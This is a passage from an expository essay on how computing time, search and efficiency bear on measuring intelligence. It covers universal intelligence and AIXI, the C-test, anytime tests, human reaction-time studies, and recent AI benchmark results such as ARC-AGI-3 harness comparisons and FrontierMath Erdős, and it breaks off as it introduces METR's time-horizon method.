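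Bostrom's distinction fits this case best. The sped-up physicist is a speed superintelligence almost by definition, and the question is whether his speed can replace Einstein's quality of thought. Suppose he has one chance in 100,000 of finding the theory in any eight-year period, and each period is an independent attempt. A million years contain 125,000 such periods, so his chance of success is about 71%. But if his habits of thought rule out the idea that gravity is curved spacetime, every attempt fails and his chance stays at zero.

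History offers only weak evidence about how much extra thinking achieves. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances from four lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by roughly as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blamed the organisation of science. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, or that people can remember only a certain number of advances. Any of these explanations would fit the same totals. A single physicist with perfect memory wouldn't have to tell colleagues what he had found, but he would have nobody to point out his mistakes.

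### Why extra time helps some methods and not others

Anytime algorithms are programs that can stop at any moment and give their best answer so far, which improves with more computing. Hutter notes that some of them eventually reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined problems, usually of search or planning. In more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, they tend to level off below it.

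| Method | Effect of more time | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Long division with a whole-number remainder | none once it finishes | the answer is already exact |
| Averaging random samples | four times the samples halve the error | random errors partly cancel |
| Blind search by length | each doubling adds one bit to the reach | each extra bit doubles the candidates |
| Hill climbing | quick gains, then often none | it stops where every small change makes things worse |
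| Fitting a straight line to an accelerating apple | none after the best line | the right curve is not among the candidates |

Hill climbing starts with one answer and keeps making small changes that improve it. It gets stuck when no small change helps, even if a much better answer exists, and extra time is then useless. Einstein was in a similar position with the *Entwurf* theory. If he had thought faster in 1914, he might have produced more arguments for the wrong equations. A program can escape by starting again from random places. If one start in a thousand leads to the better answer, the program needs about a thousand starts on average, so extra time becomes useful again.

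Restarting a search doesn't help if the right answer isn't among the candidates. For example, a formula search can't find Newton's law of gravity, however long it runs, if its variables don't include the distance between the two bodies. Computing also can't make up for details that the camera never recorded.

The method also needs a way to recognise a better answer. Chess programs can use extra time because the rules determine who has won, and the program can look further ahead towards that result. A program that generates theories of quantum gravity has no such check, so running it for longer may only produce more theories. Some systems stop before using all the time they are given, as GPT-6 Astra did in the simulated rooms.

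A program can, in theory, avoid getting stuck forever by spending half its time on its usual method and half on Levin's search, which tries every program. It will eventually find any computable answer that it can check, and it will take at most twice as long as its usual method would have taken alone. This is one way to explain why Bostrom's different superintelligences could all eventually reach the same results. But the guarantee has little practical use for an answer thousands of bits long, because the search would take longer than the stars will last.

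These differences complicate Hutter's question about identical programs. A hill-climbing program and a version that restarts whenever it gets stuck can give exactly the same answers for the first minute, so a tester who stopped both then would call them equally intelligent. After an hour, the first may still be stuck at a local optimum while the second has found a much better solution.

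## Formal tests that take account of computing time

The ranking of two programs can depend on when a test stops, so the test's designer has to decide how much computing to allow and whether to lower scores for using more of it. One of the best-known formal definitions of intelligence neither limits computing nor lowers scores for using it.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines an agent's intelligence as its success across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

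Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's description length, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Σ adds up the weighted results for every computable environment, and the total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

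Suppose an agent earns 0.8 in a 3-bit environment and 0.5 in a 10-bit one. The simpler environment adds 0.8/8 = 0.1 to the agent's score, and the other adds 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005.

An agent's score under the formula does not depend on how long it takes to choose an action, because the environment does not change until the agent acts. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, therefore gets the highest score, provided that AIXI and the formula use the same programming language. Before each action, AIXI considers every program that fits its history and picks the action with the best expected reward. No real machine could finish this calculation even for the first action. Legg and Hutter deliberately left efficiency out of their definition, though they did not think it unimportant.

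Ignoring computing time is reasonable for describing an ideal, as Solomonoff induction does for prediction, but it is a problem for a test. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe object in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010) that if computing time doesn't count, building an intelligent system looks easier than it is, because exhaustive search is enough.

They also object to the weights. They estimate that about 16 environments, each described in up to 4 bits, would account for some 95% of the total weight. An environment that took 80 bits to describe, as general relativity might in a language with well-chosen concepts, would have a weight of about 10⁻²⁴, so discovering its law would hardly change an agent's score. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Ockham's razor, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The razor gives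 an agent a reason to expect simple worlds, but it is much less clear why skill in simple worlds should count for more.

Bill Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* scores agents by the difficulty of the environments they can master. In one version of the test, the agent predicts the next binary digit from an opponent that tries to be unpredictable. Its score is the largest number m for which it learns to predict every opponent with up to m internal states. Hibbard also records how many rounds the agent needs, and fewer is better. Each round reveals one digit, so this count measures how many observations the agent needs, and the test sets no limit on computing time between rounds.

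To prove that an agent can reach any level m, Hibbard describes one that does. This agent lists every possible opponent and crosses out those whose digits don't match. For m = 10, the list would have about 10²⁷ entries, so the proof relies on brute force. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed correcting scores for computing resources. Hibbard called the proposal interesting, but he also saw a use for measuring what an agent can do regardless of its resources.

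### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo had already used computing time to grade questions. In 1998 he and a colleague published the C-test, which consists of letter series of increasing complexity k. These are three of its items:

| k | Series | Next letter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | every third letter |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | a, z, y, x alternating with a, c, e, g |
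| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | from the first d, the steps −2, +1, 0, +2 repeat |

The complexity k is Levin's Kt, which is a program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The designers wanted each series to have one explanation much simpler than any other, since otherwise several answers would be defensible.

Hernández-Orallo gave the test to people who also took an ordinary IQ test, and their scores on the two tests correlated strongly. This suggests that Kt measures part of what makes a puzzle hard for a human.

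The puzzles need not be hard for a computer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which adapts the C-test to language models, uses Kt to measure how hard a problem is for a universal search such as Levin's. If we read k as bits, such a search needs about 500 operations for the easiest of the three items and 16,000 for the hardest. At a billion operations a second, the hardest would take about 16 microseconds. These figures assume that the search uses the designers' programming language, which presumably makes it easy to step along the alphabet.

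The C-test therefore accounts for how much computing a question demands but not how much the examinee uses. A high score could come from insight, exhaustive search or a set of tricks. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a fairly simple program that did reasonably well on some IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later took this as proof that C-tests have serious limitations too.

### The anytime test

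The C-test only shows the examinee a series, much as the webcam only shows frames. Under the definition of universal intelligence, the agent can also act, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning that definition into a practical test isn't straightforward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's attempt at one is called an anytime test because the tester can stop it at any moment and still get a rough score.

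They first make the test finite by using a sample of environments and limiting the number of interactions in each. They leave out environments where the agent can reach a point from which its actions no longer affect its rewards, because the tester can't use them to distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

The tester also can't wait a year for an environment to respond. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore replace K with a measure that includes the environment's slowest response:

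Ktmax(μ, n) = the smallest value of L + log₂ t, over all programs that produce μ

L is the program's length in bits, and t is the largest number of operations it needs for any single response during the first n interactions. A 40-bit program that always responds within 1,024 operations has a Ktmax of 50. If one of its responses took a million operations, its Ktmax would be about 60. Environments with a high Ktmax are less likely to enter the sample. The formula counts the environment's computing but still leaves out the agent's.

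Rewards range from −1 to 1, and every environment must be balanced, so that an agent acting at random can expect to earn 0. In one of the paper's examples, a robot sees a white ball and a black ball in two of three cells and presses one of three buttons. The button under the white ball earns 1, the one under the black ball −1 and the remaining one 0, so random pressing averages 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball never is, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. A robot that always presses the button under the white ball averages 1.

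Physical time comes in through the order of the test:

1. Set the complexity to 1 and the time limit to one microsecond.
2. Put the agent in a new environment of about that complexity, and record its average reward when the time runs out.
3. Multiply the complexity by 1 + r/2, where r is the average reward, so that success leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones.
4. Multiply the time limit by 1.5 and return to step 2.
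5. When the test stops, average the rewards from all the environments.

Suppose a person needs one second for each action. The time limit doesn't reach one second until the 36th environment, so the person scores 0 in the first 35, which together take only about three seconds. After 48 minutes the person has been through 52 environments. If their average reward in the last 17 is 0.6, their final score is 17 × 0.6 / 52, or about 0.2. A program that was fast enough to use even the first microsecond and earned 0.6 in every environment would score 0.6.

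Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that speed matters less the longer the test goes on. However, its effect fades extremely slowly because each environment takes one and a half times as long as the one before. If the test had begun at the Big Bang, it would have reached only about 130 environments by now, and the person's 35 zeros would still be more than a quarter of the scores. A tester who knew roughly how fast the examinee was could start with a longer time limit. That would help the person but make the score harder to compare with a fast machine's.

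Their other remedy is a version of the test that limits the number of interactions instead of the seconds. They suggest giving an unknown agent both versions. If it does badly on the timed one and well on the untimed one, it is intelligent but slow. *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013) gives the example of Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis severely limited how fast he could answer and would have lowered his score on a conventional intelligence test.

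The pair of tests separates slow agents from unintelligent ones, but it can't separate fast search from good selection of hypotheses, because neither version counts the agent's operations. An agent that tried every hypothesis between actions could do very well on the untimed version, and on a fast enough computer it could do well on the timed one too.

In 2011, researchers on the anYnt project compared people with Q-learning, a simple method of learning from rewards, according to the project's *Anytime Universal Intelligence* web page. The project ended that December.

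### How to stop a fast guesser from winning

A timed test has another weakness, which Hernández-Orallo (2009), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, explains with students who have half an hour to do as many exercises as they can:

| Student | Exercises done | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2 | 42 | 18 | 43% |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

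Student 4 answers at random and gets by far the most answers right. Student 3 is the slowest but works out the method after two attempts.

A possible compromise is to multiply the share correct by the square root of the number of exercises, but a fast guesser could still win. The four students would get a seemingly fair 2.6, 2.8, 1.8 and 0.7, while a guesser who was also right 1% of the time but did 100,000 exercises would get 3.2. Hernández-Orallo argues that a fast enough guesser can beat everyone under any formula that keeps rewarding speed.

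Averaging the rewards in a balanced environment removes this advantage, since a million random actions have the same expected average as ten. But an agent can still score well without understanding the environment by acting at random, very fast, until its average happens to be positive, and then doing nothing for the rest of the test. If every reward is either 1 or −1, this strategy can produce an expected average of about 0.58.

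Hernández-Orallo's solution is to count fewer actions the longer an agent has been idle:

number of actions counted = actions taken × (time of the last action / total time), rounded down

The test averages only the first that many actions. Suppose an agent makes 100 guesses in the first second of a one-minute test, reaches a positive average and stops. Then 100 × 1/60 rounds down to 1, so only its first guess counts. If the test goes on long enough, none of the guesses count and the score is 0.

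The drawback is that the rule treats thinking like idleness. If an agent takes ten actions in the first hour and then spends nine hours working out the eleventh, only one action would count if the tester stopped just before the agent finished. Hernández-Orallo accepts that a test can't completely prevent agents from timing their actions to improve their scores, and he treats good timing as one of the things the test measures.

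### Two solvers

Suppose the answer to a problem is one of 2²⁰ candidates (about a million), so specifying it takes 20 bits. Solver A checks all of them at a billion per second. Solver B checks 2¹⁰ (1,024) candidates, including the right answer, at one per second.

A finishes in about a millisecond and B in 17 minutes, so A wins easily on elapsed time. If checking a candidate is the elementary operation, B wins, because it needs about a thousand times fewer. We can express its advantage in bits:

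bits saved = log₂ (candidates in an exhaustive search / candidates checked) = log₂ (2²⁰ / 2¹⁰) = 10

B did as well as a blind searcher that somebody had told the first 10 bits of the answer. A saved nothing.

B could have succeeded once by luck, since 1,024 candidates picked at random would have about one chance in a thousand of including the right one. The chance of two such successes in a row would be about one in a million, so a tester needs only a few problems to rule out luck.

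The problems should also differ in length, because if B saves 10 bits out of 20, it might have a trick that always saves 10 bits or a method that always saves half the bits.

| Length of the answer | A | B, if it always saves 10 bits | B, if it always saves half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 40 bits | 18 minutes | 34 years | 12 days |
| 60 bits | 37 years | 36 million years | 34 years |
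| 80 bits | 38 million years | 37 trillion years | 35,000 years |

If B always saves half, it overtakes A at about 60 bits despite running a billion times slower. On A's hardware, this version of B would solve the 80-bit problem in 18 minutes. If B always saves 10 bits, it never catches up on its own hardware. A tester who used only 20-bit problems couldn't tell which kind of solver B was, and would have little idea how B would do on a problem as long as general relativity.

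### What makes operations hard to count

The example assumes that choosing a candidate takes no computation. If B spent 2¹² operations choosing each one, it would use 2²² in total, four times as many as A. For an 80-bit answer, the same effort per candidate would be worthwhile if B saved half the bits. The comparison of Einstein with the blind enumerator had the same difficulty.

Different machines also have different elementary operations. One processor may multiply two long numbers in a single step, while another needs a thousand. If each solver's time is measured in its own steps, this difference alone shifts the comparison by about 10 bits, as much as B saved. The tester can convert the counts to steps on one reference machine, but nobody knows how to do that for a brain with any precision.

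*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) adapts Levin's measure to language models that write out their reasoning, and it requires the tester to declare a unit of running time first. One convenient choice is to count tokens, with separate weights for those the model reads and those it generates. This works for comparing two answers from one model, but it can mislead when comparing different models, because a model with ten times as many active parameters does roughly ten times as much arithmetic for each token.

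Running operations in parallel can shorten a computation without changing the total number of operations. A could divide its million candidates among a million processors and finish in about a nanosecond. B couldn't do this if each choice depended on the result of the last. A tester who reports the total should therefore also report the longest chain of steps that had to happen in order, since this chain limits how much extra hardware can help.

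A third solver might look up the answers. A table of 20-bit answers to a million different problems takes up about 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, and can return any answer in one step. If a test counts only operations, the table saves all 20 bits on every problem.

Under Levin's Kt, a solver gains nothing by storing answers. Storing one 20-bit answer adds 20 bits to the program's length and takes at most 20 off the logarithm of the search time, while storing the full table adds 20 million bits. A tester could penalize solvers for length in the same way, but a language model with billions of parameters would then start with a penalty of billions of bits, even though it can use those parameters on a huge range of problems. Spreading the penalty over all the problems in the test is fairer, but each problem's share still depends on how many there are.

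The computing that went into a solver before the test is the hardest to account for. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that a universal search finds a solution 2^Δ times faster when its description is Δ bits shorter. It also shows that the logarithm of the speed-up from past data equals the information those data share with the solution. B's 10 bits could therefore have come entirely from its training data. If the test's 20-bit answers were chosen completely at random, the training data would share no information with them, and B would do no better than A's blind search.

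If B's training took 2⁶⁰ operations and each 20-bit problem saves it about a million operations, B would have to solve about a trillion such problems to save as many as its training used. A single 80-bit problem would be enough if B saved half the bits. Whether past computing was worthwhile therefore depends on what the solver does afterwards, and the same is true of the evolution that produced human brains. It is probably most informative to report training and test computing separately, and to compare solvers with similar training where possible.

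### Fixed budgets, curves and logarithms

Once the tester has chosen a unit, they can turn operations into a score in several ways. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines two kinds of complexity that take time into account. One allows only programs that finish within a fixed number of steps, and the other is Levin's Kt. A test can likewise limit solvers to a fixed number of steps or score them the way Kt scores programs.

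With a fixed budget, every solver gets the same number of operations and either succeeds or fails. This is simple and hard to cheat. Hibbard mentions a website that ran tournaments of a prediction game like his with limits on computing. But the result depends on the limit. With 2¹⁵ checks, B succeeds and A has a 1 in 32 chance. With 2²⁰, both succeed, so the test doesn't distinguish them. If the budget is one minute of elapsed time, A succeeds and B fails.

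*A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* lets the environment change at any step of the agent's computation, so it doesn't need to set a limit. If an agent thinks too long, the situation changes in the meantime, so computing time affects the score without a separate penalty. This suits a robot crossing a road much better than the search for a theory of gravity, because the laws of gravity don't change while the physicist thinks.

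A logarithmic penalty penalizes each solver by the logarithm of the number of operations it uses, so A's penalty is 20 bits and B's is 10. It requires no limit on computation, and changing the unit adds the same amount to every penalty, so the differences between solvers stay the same. Levin's search, which is as fast as any other method up to a constant factor, uses the same penalty, which is a theoretical reason to prefer it.

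The penalty is very lenient, however. Taking a year instead of a minute adds only 19 bits, which would be absurd for a medical diagnosis. The tester also has to decide how many bits to add for a failure. If one solver solves nine problems out of ten at 30 bits each, and another solves all ten at 40, the logarithm alone doesn't determine which is better.

A tester can avoid both choices by plotting success against computing budget. The curve shows the result for every limit, including the point where one solver overtakes another. This takes more testing, and when two curves cross there may be no single ranking. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) arranges tasks by the complexity of an acceptable solution, and a tester could draw a separate curve for each level of difficulty.

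The most useful version for telling speed from selection plots success against the logarithm of the number of operations, so a faster processor doesn't move the curve. If a blind searcher tries candidates in random order, its chance of success doubles each time the number of operations doubles, until success is certain. A solver that picks at random from a list 1,024 times shorter that still contains the answer has the same curve, moved ten doublings to the left.

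## What timed tests show in people and in current AI systems

Psychologists set time limits on tests for people long before anyone had to set them for machines, and they have measured how the limits affect the results.

### Speed tests and power tests

A speed test contains tasks that nearly everyone could do correctly with enough time, such as crossing out every letter "e" on a page, so the score depends on how many a person finishes within the time limit. A power test has no time limit and its questions get steadily harder, so the score depends on which ones a person can solve. Most intelligence tests mix the two, because they contain hard questions but stop before the slowest people have finished.

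Reaction-time experiments come closest to a pure test of speed. A person presses a button when a light comes on, or presses the button that matches whichever of several lights comes on. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and Speed of Information-Processing*, combined 172 studies of mental speed with 53,542 participants. Many of the studies used reaction times. The average correlation between response time and intelligence was −0.24, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation. People who respond faster therefore tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Of two people picked at random, the faster one has the higher score about 58% of the time.

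Deary, Der and Ford (2001) tested 900 Scots in their fifties for *Reaction Times and Intelligence Differences* and found a stronger relation. The correlation between reaction time and intelligence score was −0.31 with one light and −0.49 with four. Many other studies use university students, who differ less in ability than the general population, and this lowers the correlation. But the Scottish intelligence test had a time limit, which may have raised the correlation.

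A habit of hurrying doesn't explain all of the relation between speed and intelligence. In an inspection-time experiment, a person sees two lines for a fraction of a second and then takes as long as they like to say which was longer. *Meta-analysis of the Relationship between Intelligence and Inspection Time* (Grudnik and Kranzler, 2001) combined such experiments on more than 4,100 people. People with higher intelligence scores tended to need less time viewing the lines. The correlation was −0.30, or −0.51 after correction for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a range of scores.

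### Longer time limits

Relaxing a time limit changes how some people rank against each other, but most rankings stay the same. Hamel and Schmittmann (2006) compared a 20-minute version of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a hard pattern-completion test, with the untimed version. The scores correlated at about 0.74, so roughly one pair of people in four would rank in the opposite order on the two versions. Some of those pairs would have switched even without a change in the time limit, because people's scores vary from one sitting to the next.

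More time doesn't help everyone equally. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2004) gave students more time per question on the SAT, an American university admissions test, by putting fewer questions into a 30-minute section. Scores rose by less than 10 points in the verbal part and less than 30 in mathematics, on a scale from 200 to 800. Students who scored 400 or below gained nothing, while high scorers tended to gain more. This resembles the difference between methods that can use extra computing and methods that stop improving.

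Researchers disagree about how much of the correlation between speed and intelligence comes from time limits on the tests. Vernon, Nador and Kantor (1985) found that reaction times predicted timed and untimed intelligence scores about equally well. Wilhelm and Schulze (2002) found that mental speed was more closely related to timed reasoning than to untimed reasoning. Even if the first result is right and quick people do well without a time limit, their quickness may not be what makes them good at reasoning.

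Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023) analysed 650 people and found that those who scored higher on intelligence tests were quicker on easy problems but took longer on hard ones. Low scorers may have guessed early or settled for the first answer that looked right. A test that rewarded fast answers to hard problems would penalise the people most likely to solve them.

### Estimating speed and ability separately

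If a tester records how long each answer takes as well as whether it is right, a statistical model can give each person two numbers. The Dutch psychometrician Wim van der Linden published a widely used one in 2007, in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. In a simplified form, its two main equations are:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

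ln(response time) = β − τ + random error

Here θ is the person's ability and τ their speed. Each question has a difficulty b, a typical time demand β, and a value a that determines how sharply the question separates more able people from less able ones. A third part of the model estimates the correlation between θ and τ across people instead of assuming that faster people are more able.

Suppose every question has a = 1, b = 1 and a β that corresponds to 60 seconds. Anna has an ability of 2 and a speed of 0, so she typically takes a minute per question and gets 73% right. Ben has an ability of 1 and a speed of 0.69, so he typically takes half a minute and gets 50% right. In ten minutes, Anna gets about 7 answers right and Ben gets about 10. If both answer 20 questions without a time limit, Anna gets about 15 right and Ben still gets about 10. Their ranking by raw score reverses, but the estimates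 of θ and τ stay the same.

The model describes how people perform at the pace they chose. Ben might do better if he slowed down, and the tester can find out only by making him work at several speeds.

Doubling a machine's processor speed raises τ by 0.69 and leaves θ unchanged, provided the program does the same computation. The model therefore separates speed from accuracy, which a plain timed score does not. But θ measures only how often the answers are right, so a program that checks every candidate before it answers would also get a high θ, and the model can't distinguish fast search from good selection of hypotheses.

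### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test that counts how many actions an AI system takes, not how long it takes. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released the test in March 2026. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and have a few buttons. They aren't told the rules or the goal and must discover both by playing.

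The foundation had ten members of the public try each game, and included only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, the middle performer among those who completed it provides the human baseline. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about software for playing such games, gives the official scoring formula:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the machine took. (The foundation's paper prints the square outside the cap, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. If a machine finishes only the first three of five levels and takes twice the human number of actions on each, it scores 25% × 6/15, or 10%,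 for the game.

In the paper's example, a machine that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 would earn 1%. In practice, the foundation stops a machine at about five times the human number of actions to save money, so a completed level in an official run earns at least about 4%.

Each action in this test is roughly one observation, since it produces a new picture of the game. The game waits until the machine acts, and the test doesn't limit or penalize reasoning between actions. The score therefore measures how well a machine uses its observation budget, not its computation budget, in keeping with Chollet's definition of intelligence.

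*ARC-AGI-3* lists penalising brute force among the advantages of counting actions. Counting actions does penalise a machine that presses buttons at random, and the foundation rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. But it doesn't penalise a machine that uses brute force between actions, by generating thousands of possible rules and checking them against what it has already seen. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the original puzzles in a similar way, with a brute-force search through short programs.

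ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a separate trial in which GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, the model built a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote search algorithms. A low action count in that trial could come from a good guess about the rules, a great deal of computing, or both.

Another weakness of the 25 public games is that a program can score 100% on them by replaying human moves. The foundation released such a program, which is a small version of Block's lookup table. Official scores therefore come from games the foundation keeps private.

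### One model with two harnesses

A language model needs software called a harness to play these games. The harness sends each picture to the model, stores the information the model can use later, and sends the model's moves to the game. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

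| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

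The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already found a likely reason with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense old messages, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

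Both of Astra's scores are valid. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions, and the 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get from the whole system. Mixing them is a mistake. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

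Elapsed time also fell more than token use. On the games and settings where both harnesses succeeded, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster.

ARC Prize reports that Astra, at maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only about 48% on the public games, because unfinished levels count as zero and the scoring formula squares any inefficiency.

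Several newer models have come close to the maximum or reached it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, both in early November 2026, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. These scores can be compared with Astra's 99.9% only if they come from the same kind of harness. Scores this high also hide differences, because a machine that takes half as many actions as a person gets no more credit than one that takes 7% fewer, so *VISTA* also reports total actions.

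### Cost per task and curves of accuracy

ARC Prize also publishes the cost of each result. According to its testing policy, this is the number of tokens the model used multiplied by their retail price, not what the AI company spent on computing. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost and joins each model's results at different effort settings with a line. These lines typically level off as cost rises.

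ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives two such curves for Claude Opus 4.8, on the older puzzle tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where the machine sees a few examples and fills in a grid:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| low | 88.0%, $0.67 a task | 62.2%, $1.68 a task |
| medium | 91.5%, $0.91 | 71.7%, $2.39 |
| high | 92.0%, $1.04 | 72.1%, $2.74 |
| max | 92.5%, $2.33 | no result |

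On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium costs 71 cents more and adds more than nine points, while the next 35 cents add less than half a point. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced the test, reports earlier results for a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 a task and 88% at $20,000. Spending a hundred times as much added 12 points, or about 1.8 for each doubling.

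A curve like o3's doesn't show how the model found its answers. If the lengths of the answers were spread evenly from 1 to 55 bits, a blind searcher would also gain about 1.8 points per doubling, because each doubling would let it find answers one bit longer. A tester would need separate curves for easy and hard problems to distinguish blind search from good selection.

Astra's costs on ARC-AGI-3 mostly fell as its reasoning effort increased. On the Provider Adapter, maximum effort cost $6,000 less than no reasoning effort. The model probably wasted fewer moves when it thought more about each one. On tasks with many steps, more thinking per step can therefore mean less total computing. Oddly, on the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so chance may explain some of these differences.

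These costs are hard to compare with human ones because the result depends on which human costs are counted. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. But most of that fee pays for people's time and willingness to come. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost 0.067 cents a game. By that measure, Astra cost about half a million times as much.

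Money is also a poor measure of how many operations a system performs, because companies set the prices. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that standard token prices are 20% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, so the same budget buys 25% more tokens, regardless of whether the amount of computing per token changed.

OpenAI claims that its new model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. It ran its own model at the second-highest effort setting and Fable at the highest. The highest setting can add a lot of cost for little gain. On ARC-AGI-1, it more than doubled Claude Opus 4.8's cost and raised its score by half a point. Running Fable at a lower setting might therefore have narrowed the cost gap considerably without losing much accuracy.

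Some companies also report elapsed time. In simulations of office work on a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher score in less time could come from faster chips, fewer steps or better choices, and the two figures don't show which.

### A fixed budget for open mathematical problems

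*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test of 68 mathematical problems connected with Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a preset limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

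Nobody knew the answers to the problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) in August 2026, so a model trained before then can't have memorised them. Memorisation is the main difficulty in testing a modern model on general relativity. Adamczewski and Bloom also stress that every model faces the same problems under the same budget, unlike in earlier demonstrations.

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. One solution cost $218 and took 15 hours, and the other cost $247 and took 16 hours. At that rate, Astra would reach the $300 spending limit in about 20 hours, so the 72-hour time limit hardly mattered for it. If Epoch AI had set the spending limit at $200, Astra would have solved neither problem.

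Epoch AI then made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. The cheapest of these solutions cost $363. For one of the original two problems, all six attempts succeeded, but the cost ranged from $47 to $271. Luck can therefore change the cost of solving the same problem with the same model almost sixfold.

Extra spending did not solve most of the problems. Astra failed on the other 63 in all 172 attempts, and the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, about eleven times the cost of the original run. Some of these problems may need an idea that the model rarely or never produces. Others may need only more computing, perhaps because a proof in Lean can be far longer than the same proof written for human readers. Formalising one 18-page proof by an OpenAI model took 1.2 million lines.

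Other people and companies have solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October 2026, including those Epoch AI solved itself. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI complained in September that AI companies disclose little about how they get such results. We can't compare a company's successes with Astra's two out of 68 without knowing how many problems the company attempted and how much computing it used.

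### Tasks measured in human working time

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems, also reports its results in units of time, but the time is human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*:

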